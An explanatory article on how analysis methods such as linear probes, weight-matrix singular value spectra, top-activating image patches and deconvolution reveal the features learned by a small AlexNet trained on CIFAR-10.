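# What analysis methods reveal about the features learned by an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10

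## What is a CIFAR-10 AlexNet, and what would it mean to interpret it?

AlexNet is a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto. In 2012 it won the ImageNet competition, in which entrants' programs assigned photographs to 1,000 categories, with an error rate more than ten percentage points below the runner-up's. CIFAR-10 is a much smaller collection of photographs than ImageNet's, with ten categories. A CIFAR-10 AlexNet is a version of AlexNet that researchers have made smaller to suit CIFAR-10.

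A network of this kind computes its answer from the pixels using a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights that multiply other numbers. During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody specifies which colours, edges or shapes should count towards "frog". Interpreting the network means working out afterwards which properties of a photograph its internal numbers correspond to, and which of those properties determine the answer. The CIFAR-10 version is convenient to study because it is small enough that almost any method of analysis takes little compute. It typically has about five layers of weights, compared with eight in the original, and the version described below has 1.4 million parameters, compared with 60 million.

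### The photographs and the original network

CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, a set of 80 million pictures collected by typing English nouns into image search engines. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues explain in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) that people labelled the CIFAR-10 images by hand and removed those with wrong labels, because search terms are unreliable labels. The dataset has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing in each class. Six classes are animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse) and four are vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship, truck). Each image had to contain one dominant object of its class that a person could easily identify, but viewpoint and scale could vary freely.

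Each image has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. In images this small, a dog's eye takes up perhaps one or two pixels, so there is little fine detail for the network to detect.

The original AlexNet takes images 224 pixels wide. *An Empirical Study on Position of the Batch Normalization Layer* (2019) describes its large early filters, 11 by 11 and 5 by 5 pixels, as a departure from earlier convolutional networks. The first layer moves its 11-pixel filter four pixels at a time, so on a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image the filter would have only six positions in each direction. The next pooling step would reduce this to a two-by-two grid, which is smaller than the later filters and pooling windows. Adapting AlexNet to CIFAR-10 therefore requires changing at least the first layer, and most people change much more.

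### One photograph, layer by layer

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) cut AlexNet down to two convolutional layers, two hidden fully connected layers and an output layer with one score per class. They call this version the small AlexNet.

Before the first layer, preprocessing crops the photograph to its central 28 by 28 pixels, subtracts the photograph's mean pixel value and divides by the standard deviation of its pixel values. This removes overall brightness and contrast, so no unit in the network can track them, but it preserves differences between colours.

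The first layer is a convolution. Each filter is a block of 75 weights, covering 5 by 5 pixels in 3 colours. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter one pixel along and repeats the calculation with the same weights, until it has covered the image. Zeros around the border let the filter reach the edge. The layer has 64 channels, each consisting of a filter and the map of responses it produces. Hinton and colleagues explain that using the same filter at every position assumes that the same kinds of structure can appear anywhere in a photograph.

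Each sum z then passes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the activation, max(0, z). An activation of zero can therefore mean either that the patch narrowly missed the filter's pattern or that it was the pattern's exact opposite.

Max-pooling keeps the largest activation in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood of a map. The neighbourhoods are two positions apart (a stride of 2), so a 28 by 28 map shrinks to 14 by 14. The smaller map still shows roughly where a pattern occurred, but not the exact pixel.

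Local response normalisation ends the block. It divides each activation by a quantity that grows with the activations of neighbouring channels at the same position. In the form that Hinton and colleagues give, the activation of channel *i* becomes

$$\frac{a^i}{\left(1+\alpha\sum_{j}(a^j)^2\right)^{\beta}}$$

where the sum runs over a handful of adjacent channels. Since the order of the channels is arbitrary, so is the choice of which ones compete. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, rebuilt the small AlexNet with a span of five channels, α = 0.0001, β = 0.75 and a 2 in place of the 1. At those settings the divisor stays near 1.7 unless activations run into the tens, so the competition is probably weak. Even so, an activation after this step depends on more than its own channel's filter.

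The second block repeats the sequence. Its filters are again 5 by 5, but each one spans all 64 channels below and so has 1,600 weights. These filters respond to arrangements of first-layer patterns. Pooling leaves 64 maps of 7 by 7, or 3,136 numbers. Each of the 384 units in the first fully connected layer has a separate weight for every one of these numbers, so weights are no longer shared across positions. A pattern in the top left corner and the same pattern at the bottom right can therefore have opposite effects. A layer of 192 units follows, then the ten class scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

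A unit is a single channel of a convolutional layer or a single neuron of a fully connected layer. The representation of the frog at a given layer is the list of all that layer's activations, which we can treat as a point in a space. At the second hidden layer, this space has 192 dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as greenness, that a unit or a direction in the space tracks. A direction is a weighted combination of units.

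| Stage | Activations | Weights | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 28 × 28 × 64 | 4,800 | 5 × 5 |
| First pooling | 14 × 14 × 64 | none | 7 × 7 |
| Second convolution | 14 × 14 × 64 | 102,400 | 15 × 15 |
| Second pooling | 7 × 7 × 64 | none | 19 × 19 |
| First fully connected layer | 384 | 1,204,224 | whole crop |
| Second fully connected layer | 192 | 73,728 | whole crop |
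| Output | 10 | 1,920 | whole crop |

Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of channels or the pooling stride, but we can infer both from their parameter count. With 64 channels per convolution and a stride of 2, the weights in the table and 714 biases add up to 1,387,786, exactly the total they report. *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Beguier, Andreux and Tramel, 2020) states both values for a nearly identical network that uses the full 32 by 32 image. That network has 1,756,426 parameters, more only because the wider image leaves 4,096 numbers after the second pooling instead of 3,136.

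About 87% of the parameters are in the first fully connected layer, and under 8% are in the two convolutional layers combined. These shares are a poor guide to each layer's importance. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers and no hidden fully connected layer, and it classified 83.4% of test images correctly, somewhat more than the small AlexNet does.

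The last column of the table gives the receptive field, the patch of the input image that can affect a given activation. At the first convolution it is 5 pixels wide. Each pooling window spans three neighbouring positions, which widens the field to 7 pixels. After pooling, neighbouring positions are two pixels apart, so a 5-wide filter adds four steps of two pixels. The field at the second convolution is therefore 7 + 8 = 15 pixels wide and covers 225 of the crop's 784 pixels, or 29%. It lies wholly inside the crop for only a quarter of the positions in that layer. At the other positions, part of the field falls on the zero padding around the crop or around the pooled maps.

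The same arithmetic for the original AlexNet, whose first filter is 11 pixels wide with a stride of 4, gives patches 11 pixels wide at the first convolution, 19 after pooling and 51 at the second convolution. A patch 51 pixels wide covers about 5% of a 224×224 image. A second-layer unit in the small AlexNet can respond to half a frog, while one in the ImageNet network responds to only a small patch of most objects, so we can't assume that a finding about second-layer units in one network holds in the other.

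### How well it classifies, and how well it memorises

Zhang and colleagues trained the small AlexNet on the true labels with and without two common aids to generalisation: random cropping, which gives the network slightly shifted versions of each image, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. Test accuracy was 81.22% with both, 79.66% with cropping alone, 77.36% with weight decay alone and 76.07% with neither, compared with 10% for random guessing. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.8% in all four cases.

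Fully connected networks with a similar number of parameters reached between 50% and 54% accuracy in the same experiments, without cropping. The convolutional design therefore improves accuracy by about 24 percentage points on this task. We can't tell from this comparison which features produce the gain, because filter sharing and pooling would help with many different features.

In the experiment that made the paper well known, the researchers relabelled the same training images at random and kept those labels throughout training, so one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a horse. Nothing in the images predicts these labels, so a network can only get them right by memorising them. The small AlexNet did so for 99.82% of the training images, with the learning-rate settings unchanged. It scored 9.86% on test images, which is chance level. These runs used neither cropping nor weight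 decay, and the small AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when weight decay was switched on.

A network can therefore reach near-perfect training accuracy without learning anything general about frogs. The random-label network is also a useful control for interpreting the ordinary one. It has the same architecture, the same photographs and a comparable amount of training, but no knowledge of the classes that would carry over to a new image. If an analysis method gives the same result for both networks, that result is not evidence of such knowledge. It might still reflect something learned from the photographs themselves, such as edges and colour contrasts.

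A simpler control is the untrained network, which has the same architecture but keeps its random starting weights. It shows what the architecture and the photographs produce before any learning. Khaitan and Banerjee compared all three versions of the small AlexNet by measuring how far apart the classes lie. Only the normally trained version differed much from the untrained one on this measure.

### Other networks under the same name

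Many papers report results for "AlexNet on CIFAR-10", but not all of them use this network. The miniAlexNet in *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) has the same two-block layout but several times as many filters and no response normalisation. *A Progressive Batching L-BFGS Method for Machine Learning* (2018) uses a network with three convolutional layers. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi, 2025) keeps all five convolutional layers of the original AlexNet but shrinks the filters to 3 by 3. *A Methodology for Automatic Selection of Activation Functions* (2018) also keeps the original's five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and adapts the first layer to the smaller images.

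| Network | Convolutions | Channels | Hidden fully connected units | Response normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | two, 5 × 5 | 64, 64 | 384, 192 | yes |
| Beguier and colleagues | two, 5 × 5 | 64, 64 | 384, 192 | yes |
| *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* | two, 5 × 5 | 300, 150 | 384, 192 | no |
| *A Progressive Batching L-BFGS Method for Machine Learning* | three: 5 × 5, then 3 × 3 twice | 64, 64, 64 | 384, 192 | none listed |
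| Nishikawa and colleagues | five, 3 × 3 | 96, 256, 384, 384, 256 | 1,024, 512 | none listed |

Some of these differences affect what an analysis can find. In the first three rows of the table, each first-layer filter has 75 weights, so at most 75 filters can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The wide miniAlexNet has 300 filters and must therefore have redundancy in its first layer, which the small AlexNet, with 64, may not have. Depth also matters. The receptive field at the second convolution works out to 17 pixels in the three-convolution network but only 8 in the five-convolution network of Nishikawa and colleagues, so a result about "second-layer features" in one could easily fail to hold in the other.

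Later versions of AlexNet also often replace local response normalisation with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using its mean and spread over the batch of images in the current training step. *Filtered Batch Normalization* (2020) reports 82% test accuracy for an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with ordinary batch normalisation after every layer but the last, and 84% with a modified form. The small AlexNet's accuracy is close to these figures, but that does not show that the features are the same. Response normalisation makes channels compete within one image, while batch normalisation makes a channel's output during training depend on the other images in the batch, and this difference probably affects what the channels learn.

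Much of the evidence about learned features comes from networks even less like the small AlexNet. AlexNets trained on ImageNet share its general design but learned from larger images and a hundred times as many classes. Other convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 learned from the same images but often have very different architectures. Results from either group can suggest what to look for in a CIFAR-10 AlexNet, but only an experiment on such a network can show whether it is there.

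### Present, readable and used

Suppose a method finds a feature for blue backgrounds in the small AlexNet. Such a feature would help the network classify images, since sea and sky are more likely behind ships and airplanes than behind frogs. The finding can support claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that the feature is present, meaning that some unit or direction in a layer varies with the blueness of the background. A researcher can establish this just by comparing activations across images. Even an untrained network can have such a feature, because among 64 random filters a few will happen to weight blue more heavily than red and green, and their channels will respond differently to sea and sky than to other backgrounds.

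Saying that the feature can be read out is a stronger claim, and whether it is true always depends on the tool used. The usual tool is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the frozen activations of one layer and tested on new images. If h is the representation of an image, the probe computes w · h + b, with fixed weights w and a constant b, and predicts "blue background" when the result is positive. Without a restriction such as linearity, the claim would be nearly trivial, because a sufficiently powerful decoder could extract any property of an image from its raw pixels.

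Even a simple tool can extract information about an image's class from a network that has learned nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran CIFAR-10 through a different convolutional network with 32,000 random, untrained filters and fitted a kernel classifier to its output, which amounts to solving one large system of linear equations. Test error was 17%, or 15% with regularisation, compared with 46% for a kernel classifier on the pixels themselves. The random network did better than the fully trained small AlexNet, but it was also vastly wider, so the comparison is hardly fair.

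To claim that the network uses the feature is to claim that its answers depend on it: change the activations along the blue-background direction, leave everything else alone, and the scores change. A feature can be readable without meeting this condition, and in the small AlexNet's last layer one can see exactly how. That layer multiplies the 192 activations h by a matrix W with ten rows, one for each class, and adds the biases. Ten rows can respond to at most ten independent directions. There remain at least 182 dimensions in which a shift v has Wv = 0, so that

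$$W(h+v) = Wh$$

and not one of the ten scores moves. If the hidden layer tracked blue backgrounds only along such a direction, a probe could detect them without error while the network's answers ignored them completely. The first fully connected layer has the same property on a larger scale, since it maps 3,136 numbers to 384 units and at least 2,752 dimensions of its input have no effect on anything later.

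A linear probe can also miss properties that the network uses. A layer may encode two properties only in combination, so that no linear probe recovers either one separately. The later layers are nonlinear, so they can still depend on both.

Evidence that the network uses a feature therefore has to come from an intervention, such as setting a channel to zero or changing the background of a photograph, and measuring how the scores change. But zeroing a channel can leave the layer with a combination of activations that no photograph would produce. A drop in accuracy may then result as much from the next layer receiving unusual input as from the loss of the feature.

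## What can be read from the weights alone?

The weights are fixed after training, so we can examine them without running any images through the network. This is easy in the first layer, where we can display each filter as a small colour picture. Such pictures no longer make sense from the second layer on, so researchers have instead compared whole weight matrices with random ones to find out how much of each matrix training has changed.

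### First-layer filters as pictures

The 75 weights of a first-layer filter in the small AlexNet have the same layout as the colour values of an image patch. To print the filter, we rescale its weights to the range of pixel values, so that positive weights look bright and negative ones dark.

This picture has a precise meaning. Write **w** for the filter, **x** for the preprocessed patch beneath it and b for the bias. Before the ReLU, the response is

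$$z = w\cdot x + b = \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos\theta + b$$

where θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers. Among patches of equal norm ‖x‖, z is largest when cos θ = 1, which happens when the patch is a positive multiple of the filter. The filter is therefore a picture of the patch that excites it most.

The condition of equal norm matters because a patch with twice the norm and a cosine of 0.6 contributes 1.2 times as much as a perfect match. A strong edge slightly off the filter's angle can therefore produce a larger response than a faint edge exactly at that angle. The picture also shows only the best match, while the channel responds to every patch for which z is positive.

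The best-known pictures of first-layer filters come from the original AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet. "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" (2012) shows all 96 of them, each 11 pixels wide. Many are edges or stripes at various angles and spacings, and others are blobs of colour. The network ran on two graphics processors with limited connections between them, and the filters on one were mostly colourless while those on the other were mostly coloured. The small AlexNet isn't divided like this, so there is no reason to expect its filters to separate the same way.

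There is less evidence for AlexNets trained on CIFAR-10. Other small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 usually have coarse edges and colour contrasts in their first-layer filters, so a CIFAR-10 AlexNet probably does too.

Some filters look like noise or like a nearly uniform grey. A noisy filter may have barely moved from its random starting weights. A grey one may belong to a channel that stopped responding. If z is negative for every patch in the training set, the ReLU outputs zero everywhere, the error no longer depends on the filter, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Neither appearance proves that a channel is useless, because later layers can still use a noisy filter's output.

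A 5 by 5 filter is also too small to distinguish many shapes. The outline of a round object 20 pixels across bends away from a straight line by only about 0.3 pixels between the centre of the patch and its border, so a filter can hardly distinguish it from a straight edge. Stripes need at least two pixels per cycle, so at most two and a half cycles fit in the patch. Features that resemble a wheel or a wing have to come from a later layer.

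### Why the pictures stop at the second layer

A second-layer filter in the small AlexNet spans 64 channels, which don't correspond to colours. We could print 64 grey squares for each filter, or 4,096 for the layer, but each square would show only where the response of one first-layer channel raises or lowers the filter's output.

It is tempting to replace each of those channels with its own filter picture and add everything up. This would be correct if the steps between the two layers were linear, and they aren't. Suppose one first-layer channel has the filter w, another has −w, both have zero bias, and a second-layer filter gives both a weight of +1 at the same position. Leaving aside pooling and normalisation, their combined contribution is

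$$\max(0, w\cdot x)+\max(0,-w\cdot x)=|w\cdot x|$$

which is large for an edge of either polarity, dark to light or light to dark. The added-up picture is w − w, a blank square. Max-pooling causes further trouble by discarding the exact position of each response. To obtain a picture for a deeper unit, researchers search for an input image that excites it, a method called activation maximisation.

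### Comparing a weight matrix with a random one

What remains possible with deeper weights is to ask how far they have departed from their random start. The main tool is singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_i \nu_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},\qquad Wx=\sum_i \nu_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

Each piece multiplies the input's component along a direction vᵢ by the singular value νᵢ ≥ 0 and outputs the result along uᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. If νᵢ is zero, the input's component along vᵢ does not affect the layer's output. The small AlexNet's second fully connected layer, which maps 384 numbers to 192, has 192 singular values.

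If all the weights in an n by m matrix (with n at least m) are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ, its singular values follow the Marchenko-Pastur law when the matrix is large. The law has a fixed density,

$$P(\nu)=\frac{1}{\pi m\sigma^2\,\nu}\sqrt{(\nu_{\max}^2-\nu^2)(\nu^2-\nu_{\min}^2)}$$

between the edges σ(√n − √m) and σ(√n + √m), and is zero outside them. For a 384 by 192 matrix with σ = 0.05, the edges are about 0.29 and 1.67. A singular value of 3 in such a matrix would be very hard to explain by chance. In a matrix of finite size the largest value fluctuates a little around the upper edge, so careful tests allow a small margin.

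Researchers usually model a trained matrix as random noise left over from initialization plus a learned part with few directions. The noise produces a bulk of singular values that fits the law, and a learned direction produces an outlier above the bulk only if it is strong enough. In the example above, the formula that Nishikawa and colleagues use gives a threshold of about 0.82 for the direction's singular value in the learned part alone.

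Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, added a test of whether the entries of a singular vector are distributed as they would be in a random matrix. For a vector of length m, that is a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√m. In fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, most vectors passed this test and only those with the largest singular values failed. But in the second convolutional layer of a MiniAlexNet, vectors at both ends of the spectrum deviated. That layer has only 300 singular values, and the researchers regard the result as less reliable.

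### Deleting the small singular values

If the bulk is leftover noise, the network should work without it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022) tested this in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*. They trained a MiniAlexNet on CIFAR-10 with 300 filters in the first convolutional layer and 150 in the second. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 78.5% on the test images. Another, trained on fully shuffled labels, also reached 100% in training but only 10.2% in testing.

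A convolutional layer's weights form a four-dimensional block, so the researchers first rearranged the second layer's weights into a matrix. Each of its 300 rows holds the 3,750 weights attached to one first-layer channel (150 filters times 25 positions). Each singular value therefore corresponds to one weighted combination of first-layer channels, and setting it to zero stops all 150 filters from responding to that combination.

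The researchers set the singular values to zero one at a time, starting with the smallest, and measured training accuracy as they went. The normally trained network kept its accuracy until about 90% of the values were gone, so about 30 combinations of first-layer channels were enough for it. The random-label network's accuracy dropped sharply once more than about 30% were gone, so it needed about 210 combinations. The normal network's test accuracy also depended only on the largest singular values, both in this layer and in the first fully connected layer.

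This is stronger evidence than a comparison with a random law, because it comes from changing the network and watching its answers. It shows that fitting the true labels takes far fewer directions in this layer than memorising shuffled ones. It doesn't show that the deleted 90% had no effect, since the class scores can shift a good deal before the highest one changes. Nor should we carry the percentage over to the small AlexNet, whose 64 first-layer filters may be less redundant than the 300 here. (There is also some doubt about the exact network, since the main text lists batch normalisation and the supplement response normalisation.)

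The random-label result also complicates the idea that the bulk is just noise. Staats and colleagues found that networks store memorised labels mainly in intermediate singular values, whose vectors look random by the test above. The random-label network's training accuracy depends heavily on those values. Perhaps the weights that encode arbitrary labels look patternless because the labels themselves have no pattern.

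Similarly, when researchers trained MiniAlexNets with 20% or 40% of the labels shuffled, removing small singular values from the first convolutional layer raised test accuracy. The deleted parts of the filters had evidently been making the answers worse. The separation between the rule and the noise also depends on the length of training. In fully connected networks trained for much longer than necessary, accuracy fell earlier as the researchers deleted values, and they could no longer find a clean boundary between the two.

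The size of a singular value is an imperfect guide to whether it can be removed, because a small one can matter if the error curves sharply enough in its direction. Near the end of training, removing an amount a of weight along a direction raises the error by roughly ½ca², where c is the error's curvature in that direction. The Hessian, the matrix of the error's second derivatives, contains these curvatures. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, which uses an equally wide MiniAlexNet, ties a direction's importance to both its curvature and its alignment with the weights.

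### How the spectrum changes with training

*Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (Martin and Mahoney, 2018) tracks the singular values of a MiniAlexNet's weight matrices during training on CIFAR-10. It covers only the first two fully connected layers, whose matrices are 4,096 by 384 and 384 by 192. At the start of training, both matrices fitted the Marchenko-Pastur law. Within a few epochs (passes through the training images), the largest singular values in the first layer had moved past the edge of the bulk, after which the spectrum changed slowly. The second layer changed in the same way but less clearly. Adding dropout or a penalty on large weights pushed the outliers further out.

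From these and larger networks they derived a sequence of five phases. In the first, the spectrum looks like that of a random matrix. In the second, a few values appear just past the edge of the bulk, and in the third they separate into clear outliers. In the fourth, the edge of the bulk starts to blur. In the fifth, the spectrum is heavy-tailed, with large values spread so widely that there is no boundary between bulk and outliers. A sixth phase, in which most of the matrix collapses towards zero, occurs when the penalty on large weights is extreme.

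Martin and Mahoney could produce all five main phases in the first fully connected layer by changing only the batch size, the number of images averaged in each training step. With 250 or more images per batch, the final spectrum was random-like. At 100 some values had reached the edge, at 32 the outliers were clear, and at 2 the spectrum was heavy-tailed. Test accuracy mostly improved as batches got smaller, except at the very smallest sizes. They conclude that small batches let training pick up finer correlations in the data.

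Part of this may be because the weights in the large-batch networks moved less during training. The learning rate stayed at 0.01 throughout, and one pass through 50,000 images takes 100 steps with batches of 500 but 25,000 with batches of 2. Training accuracy also fell once batches exceeded about 100 images, which suggests that those networks had not finished learning.

Later work confirmed the dependence on batch size but weakened the link between heavy tails and good performance. Meng and Yao (2021), in *Impact of classification difficulty on the weight matrices spectra in Deep Learning*, trained MiniAlexNets on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST (handwritten digits). On CIFAR-10, the spectrum of the first fully connected layer was far from the random law with small batches and moved closer as batches grew. On MNIST, it stayed close to the law at most batch sizes. With batches of 16, however, the MNIST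 network classified 99% of test images correctly, compared with 76% for the CIFAR-10 network. In experiments with artificial data, heavy tails appeared when the classes were hard to tell apart, including when the network was overfitting poor data. The shape of the spectrum seems to depend at least as much on the difficulty of the task as on how well the network has learned it.

Thamm and colleagues also dispute the mathematical form of the tails. Martin and Mahoney fitted them with power laws, in which the frequency of large values falls as a fixed power of their size. Thamm and colleagues ran formal tests on eight weight matrices and rejected a power law for six. The second convolutional layer of their CIFAR-10 MiniAlexNet was one of the two exceptions, though it has too few singular values for a strong test. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, they rejected a power law for two of the three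 fully connected layers.

### Counting the learned directions

To separate learned directions from noise, one has to choose a threshold, and that means estimating σ from a matrix that is no longer purely random. In 2025 Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways of doing so. One matches the middle 60% of the singular values to the law, and the other smooths the whole histogram and fits a curve to it. For an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 the two gave almost the same counts:

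| Layer | Singular values | Above the threshold (first method, second method) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second convolution | 320 | 59, 61 | 18–19% |
| Third convolution | 576 | 85, 89 | about 15% |
| Fourth convolution | 768 | 84, 81 | about 11% |
| Fifth convolution | 768 | 49, 44 | about 6% |
| First fully connected layer | 1,024 | 10, 10 | 1% |
| Second fully connected layer | 4,096 | 10, 10 | 0.2% |

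The matrix sizes don't match the layers the paper lists for this network. They fit an AlexNet with 64, 192, 384, 256 and 256 channels and much wider fully connected layers, so these figures probably come from that network.

To judge a threshold, the researchers estimated a score, out of 1, for how closely the singular vectors above it match those of the learned part. The score was above 0.9 in every layer of the table. They also varied how many of the largest singular values they kept in the third convolutional layer, and found a correlation of 0.92 between the score and test accuracy. I put limited weight on either result. The score assumes that the matrix is noise plus a learned part, and accuracy generally rises as more singular values are kept, so it would correlate with almost any other quantity that rises over the same range.

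The counts in the fully connected layers are more suggestive, because both layers have ten values above the threshold and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Martin and Mahoney had to set aside nine outliers to fit the law to the rest of their MiniAlexNet's first fully connected layer, although a different choice of edge gave 18. Meng and Yao typically saw K − 1 or K outliers in their artificial data with K classes. They connect K − 1 of these to differences between the class averages and the other to the overall average. The learned directions in a CIFAR-10 network's fully connected layers may likewise carry mostly information about class, but a count is not enough to confirm this.

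### What the spectrum leaves out

A weight matrix can match the random law and still contain learned information. Thamm and colleagues trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with settings that kept its weights close to their starting values. Its second hidden layer passed every test of randomness, but restoring that layer's original random weights lowered test accuracy from 50.4% to 42.3%, so the changes made in training had improved accuracy. They could detect these changes only by subtracting the starting weights, which requires a saved copy of them. Similarly, Nishikawa and colleagues found that removing the values inside the bulk in a fully connected network trained on MNIST lowered test accuracy from 98.3% to 94.2%.

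An outlier isn't conclusive evidence of learned structure either. If we multiply the incoming weights and bias of one unit in the small AlexNet's first fully connected layer by ten, and divide its outgoing weights by ten, all ten class scores stay the same for every image, because scaling a ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. But one row of the layer's weight matrix is now ten times as long, and the matrix may have gained an outlier. We can interpret outliers as learned structure only because we know roughly how large the random starting weights were.

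Even where a direction is clearly learned, its singular vector does not reveal what it detects. In the second fully connected layer, an input direction is a list of 384 weights on units whose meaning is unknown. The decomposition also forces its directions to be at right angles to each other. Suppose a layer had learned one pattern for green patches and another for horizontal edges, along input directions that partly overlap. The singular vectors could match at most one of these patterns, and usually each vector would be a mixture of both.

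## What kind of image makes a unit respond?

Beyond the first layer, a unit's weights alone don't reveal what it detects, so researchers look for images that excite it. They view a channel's responses to one photograph, collect the photographs that excite it most, project an activation back to the pixels, or compute an artificial image that excites the unit as strongly as possible. The artificial images are the most striking and have drawn the most criticism. Most of the evidence on how far to trust these images comes from ImageNet networks, and the CIFAR-10 experiments described below used architectures other than AlexNet.

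### The map of responses to one photograph

Given a photograph of a frog, a channel in the small AlexNet's second convolution outputs a 14 by 14 grid of activations. We can display this grid as a grey image, with brighter squares where the channel responded more strongly. Each square depends on a patch of the photograph 15 pixels wide, and the patches of neighbouring squares are offset by two pixels. A small green spot therefore falls within the patches of seven or eight neighbouring squares both across and down, so the grid shows only roughly where the spot is.

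The map is most useful for ruling out a wrong label. If the image that activates a channel most strongly shows a red frog on a black background, and the bright squares lie on the background, the channel probably isn't responding to the frog. But a single image can't show what else would activate the channel.

### The photographs that excite a channel most

We can run all 10,000 test images through the network and rank them by the channel's response. This requires a single number per image, and studies differ in how they compute it. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used the strongest single activation in the map. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used the average over the whole map. A 14 by 14 map with one activation of 10 and zeros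 elsewhere has an average of about 0.05, while a map full of ones has an average of 1. Using the average instead of the maximum therefore favours textures that fill the image over small patterns.

Ranking by the maximum also gives the location of the response, so we can cut out the 15-pixel patch that produced it. The test set contains nearly two million such patches, and we can show the top nine, as Zeiler and Fergus do. But at three quarters of the positions, part of the patch is zero padding. After preprocessing, zero is the photograph's average value, so the padding looks like a flat grey band, and a channel may respond to the edge where it meets the photograph. If the top patches cluster at the photograph's edges, it's worth ranking the inner positions separately.

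The top nine patches out of two million are an extreme sample. A channel might respond moderately to half of all photographs, and these responses might affect the class scores far more often than the rare peaks do. Borowski and colleagues mention a related worry, that a pattern producing 70% of the maximal activation would go unnoticed. Showing some photographs from further down the ranking is an easy remedy.

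A cut-off also makes the selection unstable. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that when strong activations are rare, most images above a threshold lie just above it, so a slight change in the threshold can replace many of them. They propose sampling from all natural images with weights that grow smoothly with the activation s(x):

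$$q(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

Here p is the distribution of natural images, β sets how strongly the sample favours high activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In one test on artificial two-dimensional data, with the two approaches matched for average activation, raising the target activation by 0.08 shifted 3.2% of the probability with a hard threshold and 1.5% with smooth weights. These small shifts in a toy problem illustrate the argument but don't show how much it matters for photographs. For a CIFAR-10 network, a simple check is to compare the top patches from the test images with those from the training images.

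### When every top patch is green

Suppose the nine patches that most excite a second-layer channel all show green. Whatever the channel responds to fits within 15 pixels, but it could be the colour, the texture of grass or part of a frog. These often occur together, so more top patches of the same kind won't tell us which it is.

Altered images can distinguish between the three explanations, because each predicts a different pattern of responses. In the table, "grass" means green with a fine texture of blades.

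| Altered patch | Channel tracks green | Channel tracks grass | Channel tracks frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green of the same average colour | strong | weak | weak |
| The original green pixels in shuffled order | strong | weak | weak |
| Grass, with more grass painted over the frog | strong | strong | weak |
| A brown frog on sand | weak | weak | strong |

If the channel responds to colour, both the plain and shuffled patches should produce a strong response. A plain patch has no contrast, and shuffling adds speckle that might itself excite or suppress the channel, so strong responses to both would support the colour explanation much more than a strong response to either alone. A greyscale version of the grass would show whether the texture is enough without the colour.

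The network's preprocessing gives every photograph the same overall contrast, so painting a busy patch plain green beforehand raises the contrast of the rest of the image. It is safer to edit the image after preprocessing.

The channel may well depend on both texture and colour. If removing the texture lowered its activation from 6 to 4 and removing the colour lowered it from 6 to 1, it would depend mainly on colour. We could then check this on unaltered photographs by comparing its responses to brown frogs and to green cars and trucks. Unaltered photographs have no editing artefacts, but they differ in many ways at once, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

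### Projecting an activation back to the pixels

A top patch shows everything in its 225 pixels, including anything the channel doesn't respond to. Zeiler and Fergus used a deconvolutional network to show only the structure that produced the activation. They applied this method to an ImageNet network closely modelled on AlexNet.

In the small AlexNet, the procedure for one second-layer activation would begin with an ordinary pass of the photograph through the network. During this pass we record which position held the maximum in each pooling window; Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches. We then set every other activation in the layer to zero and work backwards:

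1. Multiply the remaining activation by the channel's 1,600 weights. This spreads it over a 5 by 5 block of positions in the 64 pooled first-layer maps.
2. Use the switches to put each value back where the maximum had been before pooling.
3. Set negative values to zero, as the ReLU does on the way up.
4. Apply the first-layer filters in reverse, so that each value adds a scaled copy of its filter to the picture.

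The resulting picture is at most 15 pixels wide. The projection isn't a true inverse, because pooling has discarded all the values below the maximum and no step undoes response normalisation. Setting negative values to zero also removes the evidence that counted against the pattern. Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that the projection tends to look like a piece of the photograph, since the switches come from it, so an outline in the picture may owe much of its shape to the photograph.

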